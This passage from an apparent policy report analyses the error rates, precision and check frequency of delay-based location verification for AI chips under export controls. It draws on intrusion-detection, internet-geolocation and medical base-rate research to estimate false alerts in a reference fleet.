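The odds of diversion are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. In the reference fleet, they are 0.003 ÷ 0.997, or 0.00301. Multiplying by 900 gives odds of 2.71 to 1 that an alert is true. Precision is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 2.71 ÷ 3.71, or 73%.

Doctors use the same formula to interpret medical tests. *Bayes at the Bedside* explains that they call sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate the positive likelihood ratio. Habibzadeh treats this ratio as a fixed property of a test, whereas precision varies with how common the disease is in each place. If a chipmaker runs a trial, it can therefore measure the ratio of 900, but it can't promise a given precision without knowing how many of its customers' chips are somewhere they shouldn't be.

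If the base rate stays the same, true and false alerts both grow in proportion to the fleet, so precision does not change. A fleet of 100,000 chips with the 0.3% base rate would produce 270 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and precision would again be 73%. But if a government tripled the reference fleet to 15,000,000 by enrolling chips that nobody diverts, the base rate would fall. There would still be 13,500 true alerts, but false alerts would rise to 14,985 and precision would drop to 47%.

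If the base rate could be five times higher or lower, so could the odds that an alert is true. Scaling the default base rate to the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling gives a range of 0.13% to 0.73%. The odds then range from 1.2:1 to 6.6:1, and precision from 54% to 87%.

The same uncertainty matters less when precision is already high. Precision would range from 92% to 99% around a base rate of 3%, but from 11% to 40% around 0.03%. A better smuggling estimate would therefore change the forecast little for a fleet with many smuggled chips, but could change it much more for a fleet with few.

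Improving sensitivity would raise precision only slightly. If the check caught every diverted chip instead of 90% of them, precision would rise from 73% to 75%. Cutting the false-alert rate by a factor of ten instead would raise precision to 96%. Sensitivity still matters because the check would catch another 150 diverted chips for each percentage point gained.

### The break-even false-alert rate

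Half the alerts are true when the odds equal one. Setting the formula to one and solving for the false-alert rate gives:

**break-even false-alert rate = sensitivity × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)**

The break-even rate is 2.8% at a base rate of 3%, 0.27% at 0.3%, and 0.027% at 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, most alerts are true only if the share of lawful chips wrongly flagged is smaller than the share of chips that smugglers have diverted. The reference check wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful chips, which is well below the break-even rate in the default case but nearly four times the break-even rate in the 0.03% case.

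A regulator might want more than half the alerts to be true. For nine in ten to be true, true alerts must outnumber false ones nine to one, so the false-alert rate can be at most one-ninth of the break-even rate. At the default base rate, that is 0.03%.

The formula can also give the base rate at which half the alerts are true. With 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alert rate, that happens when smugglers have diverted about 0.11% of the fleet, or 5,550 chips. If they divert 15,000 chips a year from a new fleet and none are recovered, the total reaches 5,550 after about four and a half months. Until then, most alerts in each round would be false, and officials who judged the scheme on its first few rounds could easily conclude that the technology didn't work.

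Precision would stay low if fast investigations kept the number of diverted chips in the fleet small. With about 1,250 diverted chips, each round would produce about 1,125 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, for a precision of 18%.

### Why "99.9% specific" misleads

A check with 99.9% specificity raises no alert for 99.9% of the 4,985,000 lawful chips in the reference fleet. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, which here is 13,500 of 18,485, or about 73%. For precision to reach 99.9%, the check could raise only 13 or 14 false alerts alongside the 13,500 true ones. It could then flag no more than one lawful chip in about 369,000, which is a specificity of 99.9997%.

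The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the target is, and trained people often commit it. *Explaining computation of predictive values* describes a study in which 95 of 100 physicians estimated the precision of a screening mammogram at 70% to 80%, when it was 7.8%.

More recently, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. The participants saw the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as percentages and had to work out the chance that a patient with a positive result was ill. Between 65% and 93% of them got each problem wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, and on average participants' confidence in their wrong answers outweighed their confidence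 in their right ones. The study was small and used volunteers, but the result fits decades of earlier research.

Hefter and colleagues also give an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, that is similar to the chip problem. If a rapid Covid test has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 81.6% of its positive results are true when a tenth of the people tested are infected. That share falls to 2% when 5 in 10,000 are infected.

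Counts are easier to reason with than odds. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with medical and psychology students, 36.2% of answers were correct when the students worked with numbers of people, against 21.6% when they worked with odds and likelihood ratios. Odds are convenient for a forecaster, but an official deciding what to do with the alerts is better served by "13,500 true and 4,985 false". Judging by the trial, many readers will get the precision wrong even with counts, unless someone calculates it for them.

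Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, can mislead in the same way. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects to this measure because harmless events dominate it. In the reference fleet, the location check is 99.87% accurate, but a check that passed every chip would still be 99.7% accurate.

The other is "false alarm rate". Erbacher found that some security papers use the term for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, and others for the share of alarms that are false. One survey compared figures from different papers as if they used the same definition. In the reference fleet, the rate would be 0.1% under the first definition and 27% under the second. If a regulation capped the "false alarm rate" of location checks without specifying the denominator, vendors could choose the definition that gave the lower rate.

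### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) asked how good an intrusion detection system (software that watches computers for break-ins) must be before its alarms are worth reading. He applied the basic idea from earlier work by Matthews to an imaginary site with a few dozen users.

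The site's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million come from an intruder, an event rate of 0.002%. Even if the software catches every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms will be true only if its false-alarm rate is about 1 in 100,000. If it catches 70% of intrusions with the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms will be true.

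Axelsson then tried a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same as the reference fleet's. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the site would get about 100 false alarms daily and at most two true ones. About 2% of the alarms would be true, and he thought that by then nobody would care when one went off. He considered even 50% false alarms a lot to ask of an operator, although his evidence came from power stations and factories because nobody had tested this in computer security.

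In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any existing method could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions. He was slightly more optimistic a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which compared that requirement with published test results. Systems that looked for unusual behaviour raised false alarms at least ten times too often, but the best system that matched known attack patterns came close to the requirement. US export restrictions kept him from examining the data behind that result.

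Later developers did not heed the warning. Erbacher estimates that false-positive rates fell at most tenfold in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data grew by much more. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a team that built a detector for malicious commands, got far more false positives than it expected, and only later traced them to the base-rate fallacy.

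That team accepted the extra false alarms and had analysts sift them, because a stricter detector would have missed more attacks. Location checks involve the same trade-off. Suppose a verifier allows longer delays before raising an alert, which halves the false-alert rate to 0.05% but lowers sensitivity from 90% to 60%. Precision rises from 73% to 78%, because the ratio of sensitivity to false-alert rate rises from 900 to 1,200. But the check misses 6,000 diverted chips instead of 1,500. Missing 4,500 more chips to avoid about 2,500 false alerts looks like a bad choice, unless there are too few investigators to handle the alerts.

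Axelsson's reasoning applies to chips because nearly everything being checked is innocent in both cases, so the false-alert rate largely determines how useful an alert is. His false-alert rate of 1 in 100,000 is not the right target here because it is based on a much lower event rate, which would mean only 100 diverted chips in a fleet of 5,000,000, compared with 1,500 in the lowest case considered here. If 0.3% of the fleet were diverted and the checks had 90% sensitivity, a false-alert rate of about 1 in 740 would make two-thirds of the alerts true.

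A round of location checks also has an obvious unit to count, the chip. Axelsson, by contrast, had to decide how many log records make up one event, and he admitted that a different choice might suit other attacks better.

The analogy fails when checks are repeated over time. Axelsson's scenario concerns what he calls "immediate" attacks, where the intruder leaves only a few records and the software has to classify them right away. He notes that someone who works for longer under a stolen identity would leave more traces. A diverted chip is more like that impostor, because the verifier can check it again. Avellar and Grunewald point out that diverted computing power is hard to reclaim, so a chip that has reached a forbidden country will usually still be there next week.

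A closer parallel is *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which is about detecting whether a user is a hacker rather than whether an event is an attack. Few users are hackers, so responding to every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes a waiting-time policy instead of an immediate response to each signal. A verifier could likewise wait after a failed check, because a lawful chip on a congested line may well pass the next one.

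## What is known about the error rates of location checks

The main studies of AI chip location checks report neither a false-alert rate nor a sensitivity, and Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence gives no error rate for location. The 0.1% false-alert rate and 90% sensitivity used for the reference fleet are therefore not based on measurements. Researchers have tested similar checks on ordinary internet computers, and in the most relevant test, between 2% and 13% of machines whose stated locations were correct failed. At a 2% false-alert rate, one round of checks on the reference fleet would produce 99,700 false alerts instead of 4,985, and only 12% of all alerts would be true.

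That test is old and small, and its task was harder than telling whether a chip is in China, so 2% may well be too pessimistic. But nobody has shown that 0.1% is achievable.

### Evidence from AI chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls the 2024 IAPS study by Brass and Aarne the most detailed analysis of the delay-based method. The study contains one rough error estimate, for a verifier who assumes that signals might travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no smuggler could exceed, instead of the slower speed in glass fibre. This assumption makes every circle's radius 1.5 times as long, so lawful chips fairly close to a landmark may answer too slowly to pass. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen "in more than 50% of cases".

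The study calls these failures false negatives because it treats a confirmed location as a positive result. Under the definitions used for the reference fleet, they are false alerts. The 50% figure is an impression and applies only to the strictest version of the check. Calibration could lower it somewhat, according to the study.

Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful prototype of the method for Nvidia's H100 AI chip. They describe the prototype as rudimentary and give no figures for it. They also rate the effectiveness of delay-based checks as "High", the same as on-site inspections and above video inspections, but this rating isn't a number that a forecaster could use in a formula.

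Other specialists treat the error rate as an open question. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It lists unsolved problems, including how to keep false positives down, how accurate the checks can be near countries under export controls, and whether they would scale to millions of chips. An unsigned proposal based on the IAPS study expresses more confidence in the technology, but also says that accuracy in permitted countries "requires empirical validation".

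### Tests on other computers

The closest thing to a measured error rate comes from *CPV*, a 2015 paper by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot about websites that need to know where their visitors are. Three servers surrounding a computer's claimed location time messages to and from the computer, then decide whether it is inside the triangle the servers form. In April 2013 the team tested this on 80 computers in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a shared research network. They drew 34 triangles, and for each one, all the computers not used as its corners claimed to be in the middle. This produced 146 honest claims and 2,301 false ones.

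The check rejected 12% to 13% of the honest claims and accepted 7% to 9% of the false ones (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places). Many of the honest computers were close to the edge of their triangle. When the team left those out, the check rejected 2% of the honest claims (its false-alert rate) and accepted about 1% of the false ones, which is a sensitivity of about 99%.

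The 2% false-alarm rate and the 99% detection rate should both be treated with caution. The team chose the thresholds for each triangle after seeing which computers were honest, so the check would probably be less accurate on new computers. The published percentages are also consistent with a group of about 50 honest computers after edge cases were excluded, in which case the 2% is one machine. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 11%. The dishonest computers claimed false locations but didn't try to distort the timings, so 99% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction for smuggled chips.

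Kohls and Diaz (2021) tested VerLoc, a system in which the computers in a network estimate each other's locations by timing messages between them. In a simulation of 1,000 machines across fifteen European countries, with none cheating, it identified the right country 92% of the time. If every wrong country triggered an alert, the false-alert rate would be 8%. A check for smuggling should do better, because telling Belgium from China is much easier than telling Belgium from the Netherlands.

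Kohls and Diaz then used timings from 943 real machines in Europe. The median error was 60 km and the mean was 178 km. They also scored how well each machine's timings fitted its claimed location. Two-thirds of the machines scored above the chosen threshold, so a verifier who treated a low score as an alert would have flagged the other third. Some of those alerts might have been true, since the owners had entered the machines' locations themselves and Kohls and Diaz suspected that a few were badly wrong.

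### From kilometres to false alerts

Most research on internet geolocation reports a median error in kilometres, which only shows that half the machines had a smaller error. A false-alert rate of 0.1% depends on the error of the worst machine in a thousand, so a small median doesn't imply a low false-alert rate. The unsigned proposal comes close to assuming it does when it calls a median error under 100 km adequate for telling whether chips are still in a permitted country.

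Two networks can have the same median location error and nearly the same mean error but different false-alert rates. For example, the estimated location in a network of 100 computers might be off by 60 km for 51 computers and by 300 km for the other 49. In a second network of 100, it might be off by 60 km for 99 computers and by 12,000 km for the last one. Both networks have a median error of 60 km and a mean of nearly 180 km, almost exactly what Kohls and Diaz found. If the nearest forbidden country is 2,000 km away, the first network raises no false alerts, but the second may raise one, a false-alert rate of 1%.

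The false-alert rate depends on the share of lawful chips whose location uncertainty is larger than their distance to the nearest forbidden territory. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, describes a protocol that used measurements from 450 servers to place about 45% of honest computers to within 100 km and about 95% to within 1,000 km. At those rates, up to 5% of lawful chips would fail the check at a site 1,000 km from forbidden territory, and up to 55% would fail at a site 100 km away. The real shares would be somewhat lower, because the uncertain area may stretch away from the border instead of across it.

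The false-alert rate of a location check depends on where the chips are. IAPS notes that Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and that Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China. A data centre in Brazil is far from both countries. Suppose 90% of a fleet is at remote sites with a false-alert rate of 0.01%, and 10% is at sites near a border with a rate of 5%. The average rate is then 0.51%, five times the rate assumed for the reference fleet, and the border sites produce 98% of the false alerts.

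Whether a lawful chip raises an alert depends as much on the signal speed the verifier assumes as on geography. IAPS gives an example, using real ping times between data centres, in which a chip in Tokyo responds to a ping from a landmark in Osaka, about 400 km away, with a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China, so it passes. If the verifier instead assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit becomes 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai, and the chip raises an alert. With a landmark in Tokyo, the chip would probably pass under either assumption.

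In the same example, a chip resold to Shanghai has a delay of 24.24 milliseconds to Osaka. Any cut-off between 5 and 24 milliseconds would separate these two chips. In a fleet of millions, some lawful chips will have delays as long as those of diverted ones, so raising the cut-off would reduce false alerts but miss more diversions.

The table applies the published failure rates to the reference fleet, with 0.3% of chips diverted and 90% sensitivity.

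| Test | What counts as a failure | Honest machines that failed | False alerts per round | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues, edge cases left out | Check places the machine outside its triangle | 2% | 99,700 | 12% |
| Abdou and colleagues, all machines | The same | 12.3% | 613,000 | 2% |
| Kohls and Diaz, simulation | Check names the wrong European country | 8% | 399,000 | 3% |
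| *BFT-PoLoc* | Uncertainty is 1,000 km or more | 5% | 249,000 | 5% |

A chip scheme could do better than all of these, because large data centres have better connections than most of the machines in these tests, and a verifier can rent landmark servers close to them. But Kohls and Diaz excluded machines with too few measurements, whereas a location check has to count a lawful chip that is switched off or unreachable as an alert.

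### Why lawful chips fail

The largest technical cause is probably routing. Internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks, which can send it on long detours. According to IAPS, a message from Seoul to Shanghai and back takes about 356 milliseconds on average, while the round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away, takes 349. Congestion also adds delay, though usually for a shorter time. Some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add more delay, and a data centre's firewall may block the landmark's messages until somebody changes the settings.

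An outdated register also causes false alerts, and so can the way a location is entered. Kohls and Diaz had to leave many machines out of their study because the owners had misspelt the name of their town or named one too small for the list of world cities. They also cite earlier work on the anonymity network Tor, in which 194 of 6,042 relays (3.2%) were in a different country from the one listed in a standard location database. A chip register based on sales records should be more accurate, but if 3.2% of the entries for the reference fleet were wrong, they would cause about 160,000 false alerts.

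A diverted chip may stop reporting or report a false location, which lowers the check's sensitivity if the verifier excuses the missing reports or believes the false ones.

### How many clean checks prove a low rate

Suppose a chipmaker tests lawful chips at known sites and gets no false alerts at all. This doesn't show that the false-alert rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent checks all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

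**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The tester needs 3,000 clean checks to show that the rate is below 0.1%, the rate assumed for the reference fleet, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

In practice the tester should plan for more than 30,000 checks. If the true false alert rate is exactly 0.01%, a run of 30,000 checks will produce three false alerts on average, with only a 5% chance of none. Even if the true rate is 0.001%, a run of that size will produce at least one false alert about a quarter of the time. A single false alert in 30,000 checks raises the upper bound on the rate to 0.016%, and the tester then needs about 47,000 checks in total, with no further false alerts, to bring it below 0.01%.

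In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of relying on a secret key. They rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran their program 480 times in total. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time when they compared a single new run with the stored fingerprints, and every time when they used the better match of two runs. Because the test was small, the 95% interval for the two-run result still extends down to 98.5%, so the error rate could be as high as 1.5%. If a check failed to recognise lawful chips at that rate, it would produce about 75,000 false alerts per round in the reference fleet.

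The experiment also measured identity, not location, so any identification errors would add to those from slow replies. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation in that time would be 29 milliseconds, enough to add 2,900 km to the radius of the circle. Tee and Happel say that the run time has to be consistent, and that the fingerprints need testing on many more chips, at different temperatures and after the chips have travelled.

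### Why checks at one site count for less

The 3 ÷ n rule requires independent checks. A company could check 1,000 chips in one building every day for 30 days and report 30,000 passed checks. But those chips share an internet connection, a nearby landmark and probably a single entry in the register, so nearly all the checks will pass or nearly all will fail, depending on the connection. The company would learn a lot about that building but very little about others.

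Suppose that one lawful site in a hundred has a network connection so indirect that its chips always fail the location check, and that all sites are the same size. The false-alert rate for the whole fleet is then at least 1%. A trial at one randomly chosen site has a 99% chance of missing the problem, no matter how many chips it includes or how long it lasts. To show that fewer than 1% of sites have such a fault, the tester needs to check about 300 randomly chosen sites and find no fault at any of them. Showing that fewer than 0.1% do takes about 3,000. A real fleet may have fewer sites than that, in which case the tester should check all of them.

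The results from Abdou and colleagues fit this pattern. Excluding edge cases, false rejections fell from 24% with one round of measurement to 4% with ten rounds and 2% with 100. Going from 100 rounds to 600 made no further difference. Three of the computers had exceptionally long delays that the team could not explain, and taking more measurements does not help when a connection is persistently slow.

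Sensitivity is harder to test, because nobody has a set of smuggled chips with known locations. A chipmaker could put 100 of its own chips in the wrong places and count the alerts. If 90 chips raised alerts, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from 82% to 95%. For the reference fleet, that means between 12,400 and 14,300 true alerts, which is a tolerable range. But the test chips would belong to people with no reason to hide them, so the result may not apply to smuggled chips.

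### Estimating diversion from alert counts

Once checks begin, officials will want to work backwards from the number of alerts to the number of diverted chips. If they know both error rates, this is easy:

**diverted share = (alert share − false-alert rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alert rate)**

The reference fleet of 5,000,000 chips produces 18,485 alerts, or 0.37% of chips. Subtracting the false-alert rate of 0.1% leaves 0.27%, and dividing that by 0.899 (the detection rate minus the false-alert rate) gives 0.3%, the correct share of chips that are out of place. Using the wrong error rates would produce very different estimates from the same alerts.

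| Assumed false-alert rate | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated diverted share | Estimated diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.36% | 17,800 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.30% | 15,000 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.19% | 9,400 |
| 0.3% | 90% | 0.08% | 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.45% | 22,500 |

If the false-alert rate were 0.37%, every alert could come from a lawful chip. All the false-alert rates in the table are lower than any rate found in the tests on other computers, so an official with only the alert count and the published evidence could not be sure that any chips had been diverted.

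The problem is worse when diversion is rare. With 1,500 diverted chips, the reference fleet raises about 6,350 alerts. An official who thought the false-alert rate was 0.12% instead of 0.1% would estimate that only about 390 chips had been diverted. At 0.13%, the formula gives a negative number. Monthly changes in the alert count are equally hard to interpret, because a rerouted cable can raise the count as much as a large increase in smuggling would.

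Investigating a random sample of the alerts would give a direct estimate of precision, the share of alerts that are true. Suppose inspectors pick 200 of the 18,485 alerts at random, find out what happened to each chip, and conclude that 146 were diverted. Their estimate of precision would be 73%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 79%. That puts the number of true alerts between 12,400 and 14,600 without any assumption about the false-alert rate. To estimate how many diverted chips raised no alert, they would still have to assume a sensitivity, unless they also inspected chips that passed.

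### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association's full complaint about the Chip Security Act was that its tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters answer that the method already works. IAPS considered a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap in 2024, Avellar and Grunewald point to the H100 prototype, and Representative Foster cites an assurance he says Nvidia's staff gave him privately.

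The two sides are partly talking about different things. A prototype shows that a chip can sign a reply and that a server can time it. Foster's account, if accurate, shows that Nvidia's staff believed they could build this into products. Neither is evidence of how often lawful chips would fail the check, which could be one in a thousand or one in twenty. At the second rate, investigators would get more false alerts than they could handle, even if the technology worked as designed. On the evidence so far, it looks wrong to call the basic check "infeasible", though it is fair to call its error rates untested.

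Avellar and Grunewald quote a version of the bill that calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Without an error standard, a company could argue that a check with many false alerts is not appropriate, and the Commerce Department could argue that any check that works is appropriate.

Nvidia could settle much of this itself. It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and it must know where many of them are from its own site visits. Timing one signed reply from each GPU would give more than three times the 30,000 results needed to test for an error rate of 0.01%, if the GPUs are spread over enough sites. It would help if Nvidia published the number of lawful chips that failed, the number of sites they came from, and the distance from each site to the nearest forbidden territory.

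## How repeated checks change the count

Checking chips more often multiplies the false alerts but leaves the number of diverted chips the same. Suppose smugglers divert 15,000 of the reference fleet's 5,000,000 chips over a year. Checking every chip once, at the end of the year, would produce about 5,000 false alerts, with the single-round precision of 73%. Daily checks would produce about 1,825,000 false alerts over the year and at most 15,000 true ones, so precision would fall to about 0.8%.

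The verifier can recover much of that precision by waiting for a chip to fail twice before raising an alert. This works well for network faults that clear up by the next day, but it doesn't help when a chip's register entry is outdated, because the chip will fail every check until somebody corrects the entry.

### Daily checks against one yearly check

The daily figure is based on a fleet that starts the year with no diverted chips and then loses about 41 a day to diversion. Each diverted chip counts once, on the day a check first catches it, and the verifier then takes it off the register. Lawful chips stay on the register, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing each day's check, even if it has failed before.

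The checks would therefore produce about 5,000 false alerts and 41 true ones every day. Investigators would have to go through more than 120 alerts for each diverted chip they found.

The formula for a single round gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the right base rate. On a typical day the fleet contains about 46 diverted chips, of which smugglers took 41 since the last check and earlier checks missed five, so the base rate is 0.0009%. Using 0.3% for every daily round instead would predict 13,500 true alerts a day, or almost 5 million a year from only 15,000 diverted chips.

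Something similar happens if the verifier leaves the diverted chips on the register after finding them, because they keep failing every day. The checks would then produce about 2.5 million true alerts and 1.8 million false ones over the year. Precision would be 57% instead of 0.8%, but investigators would have found the same 15,000 chips. A precision figure for repeated checks means little unless readers know whether it counts repeat alerts.

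### How many lawful chips get flagged

If errors are independent from day to day, the 1,825,000 false alerts come from about 1.5 million lawful chips, because some chips fail more than once. A lawful chip has a 0.999 chance of passing each check, so its chance of passing all 365 is 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%. The other 31% of lawful chips raise at least one alert during the year, and some 260,000 chips raise two or more.

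Counting chips instead of alerts barely improves the precision. Of the chips that the checks flagged during the year, about 1% would have been diverted.

For an owner of 1,000 lawful GPUs, daily checks would produce at least one false alert on nearly two days out of three. The unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS study suggests that chips could automatically slow down or shut off after failed checks, though only once thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. If one failure were enough to trigger this, daily checks would slow down or shut off almost a third of the lawful fleet at some point in the year.

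The Standard reports that the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. If a chipmaker treated every failed check as grounds for suspicion, it would send the government about 5,000 mistaken notices a day.

### What frequency buys

More frequent checks find diverted chips sooner. Suppose the checks are T days apart and a smuggler takes a chip at a random moment between two of them. The next check comes T/2 days later on average. If it misses the chip, the verifier has to wait another T days for the next chance. With sensitivity s, it takes 1/s checks on average to catch a chip, which means 1/s − 1 extra intervals after the first check. Adding the two parts gives:

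**mean delay = T × (1/s − 1/2)**

With 90% sensitivity, the mean delay is 0.61 times the interval. The table applies this to the reference fleet, counting a month as 30 days.

| Frequency | False alerts in a year | Diverted chips found in the first year | Precision | Mean delay to detection | Lawful chips flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1,825,000 | 15,000 | 0.8% | 0.6 days | 31% |
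| Weekly | 260,000 | 15,000 | 5% | 4 days | 5% |
| Monthly | 60,000 | 14,900 | 20% | 18 days | 1.2% |
| Yearly | 5,000 | 13,500 | 73% | 223 days | 0.1% |

Each increase in how often chips are checked adds more false alerts than the last and speeds up detection by less. Going from yearly to monthly checks adds 55,000 false alerts, about four for each diverted chip, and finds the average diverted chip 205 days sooner. Going from monthly to weekly adds another 13 false alerts per diverted chip and finds it 14 days sooner. Going from weekly to daily adds another 104 and finds it less than four days sooner.

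The delay also determines how many diverted chips are undetected at any given time. If 41 chips are diverted a day, the average is about 25 with daily checks, 750 with monthly checks and, once the scheme has run for some years, 9,200 with yearly checks.

Whether detecting a diverted chip a few days earlier is worth 1.5 million false alerts depends on what investigators can do with the extra time. They probably can't get the chip back, but they can stop the next shipment. Suppose a front company buys 100 chips every week and sends them all to China. A monthly check would expose the first lot after about 15 days, by which time two more lots would have gone. With a yearly check, about 26 more lots would have gone, or 2,600 chips. Weekly checks would usually catch the company before its second lot left, so daily checks would add almost nothing. These estimates assume that somebody acts on the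 alert at once, which is optimistic if it arrives among thousands of others.

Frequent checks can't detect every missing chip quickly, because the delay-based method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. If a scheme allows 60 days for shipping and installation, a chip that disappears on the first day triggers no alert before day 60. Detecting its loss would take an average of about 64 days with weekly checks and 61 with daily ones.

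### The schedules that exist

The only detailed schedule for checking a large fleet of AI chips comes from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia runs its integrity checks "daily or on demand", but they test only whether a GPU is genuine and untampered with, not where it is.

NVIDIA's *Configuration*, a technical page for the program that customers install on their machines, gives the default intervals:

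| What the program does | Default interval | Can the operator change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks | 1 minute | Yes, from 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory of the machine | 1 hour | Yes, with a minimum of 5 minutes; can be switched off |
| Integrity check (attestation) | 24 hours | Yes, with a minimum of 5 minutes; can be switched off |

The page's list of monitoring components includes temperature, memory, power and network hardware, but not location. Neither the page nor the user guide gives an interval for location checks. Nvidia may still have a schedule for the location technology it is developing.

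If Nvidia ran a location check on the same daily default, the 100,000 or so GPUs it already monitors would raise about 36,500 false alerts a year at the reference rate of 0.1%. On the hourly inventory schedule, the reference fleet would raise nearly 44 million false alerts a year, though diverted chips would be found after 37 minutes on average. Sending another ping takes almost no resources, so a verifier could easily adopt a schedule like this without considering who would read the results.

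Another problem is that the operator controls these settings. A cloud company can reasonably decide how often to test its own hardware for faults, but a company smuggling chips shouldn't be able to decide how often the verifier checks their location.

The June draft of the Chip Security Act sets no frequency for location checks. Avellar and Grunewald don't set one either, proposing only that BIS "periodically" ask exporters or owners to start a check. They also mention a rule already in force that requires Data Center Validated End Users, which are data-centre operators that BIS has approved in advance, to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Twice-yearly location checks of the reference fleet would produce about 10,000 false alerts a year, and the mean delay would be about 112 days.

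### Faults that pass and faults that stay

In the calculations so far, each check is independent, so a chip's failure today doesn't affect its result tomorrow. Real faults last for some time, and their duration matters as much as their number.

Two fleets could each raise 5,000 false alerts a day, or 1,825,000 a year, for different reasons. In the first, all the false alerts come from brief network faults that strike chips at random. About 1.5 million lawful chips raise an alert during the year, but rechecking clears nearly all of them. In the second, all the false alerts come from 5,000 outdated register entries. The same 5,000 chips fail every day, so rechecking doesn't clear them. If an official corrected each entry after its first alert, the yearly total would fall to 5,000, plus any alerts caused by new errors.

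Some causes clearly belong to one group or the other. A congested line usually clears. According to the unsigned proposal, most denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a landmark server with traffic to stop it working, last only hours. But an internet provider that sends domestic traffic through another country will probably do the same tomorrow.

Location records in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software can easily go stale. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", groups of machines in similar locations, such as one data centre or one country. New machines appear as unassigned, and somebody has to put them in a zone by hand. An administrator can also set a zone label when enrolling a machine. According to *Usage*, the software's command reference, the program keeps the old label if the administrator later enrols the machine again without giving a zone.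 A company could therefore move a server from Johor to Jakarta and enrol it again, and its label would still be Johor. NVIDIA doesn't say that it uses these labels to verify location. If a location check did rely on them, every GPU in that server would fail every check until somebody changed the label.

A register that BIS built from its own paperwork would have a similar weakness. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings record how many chips a customer has received in total, not how many are on site today. Chips that broke and were scrapped would stay on the register.

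Repairs alone could use up the whole false-alert allowance. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, staff would replace 22,500 chips a year in the reference fleet. If it took 81 days to record each replacement in the register, about 5,000 removed chips would still be listed at any time, and they would fail every check. The false-alert rate would then be 0.1% even without network faults. To keep the number of removed chips on the register down to 500, the owner would have to report each replacement within about eight days.

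A landmark server can't distinguish a removed chip from a smuggled one, because neither replies. The command reference advises operators to disconnect a machine from Fleet Intelligence when they decommission it, and a disconnected machine sends no more data. The unsigned proposal would make owners report resales and decommissioning, which should help, although a smuggler could falsely report that a chip had broken.

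### Requiring two failures in a row

A simple way to deal with temporary faults is to raise an alert only when a chip fails two checks in a row. The unsigned proposal similarly recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when it shows a consistent pattern of suspicious readings.

A lawful chip fails one check with probability a, which is 0.1% in the reference fleet. If failures are independent, the chance of two failures in a row is a², or one in a million. If they are not, the chance also depends on r, the correlation between the results of consecutive checks, which is 0 when the first result does not help predict the second and 1 when the two results are always the same.

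1. Score each check as 1 if the lawful chip fails and 0 if it passes. The average score is a, and its variance is a(1 − a).
2. The covariance of two consecutive scores is the probability that both are 1, minus a².
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so the covariance equals r·a(1 − a).
4. Adding a² back gives the probability of two failures:

**probability that a lawful chip fails twice in a row = a² + r·a(1 − a)**

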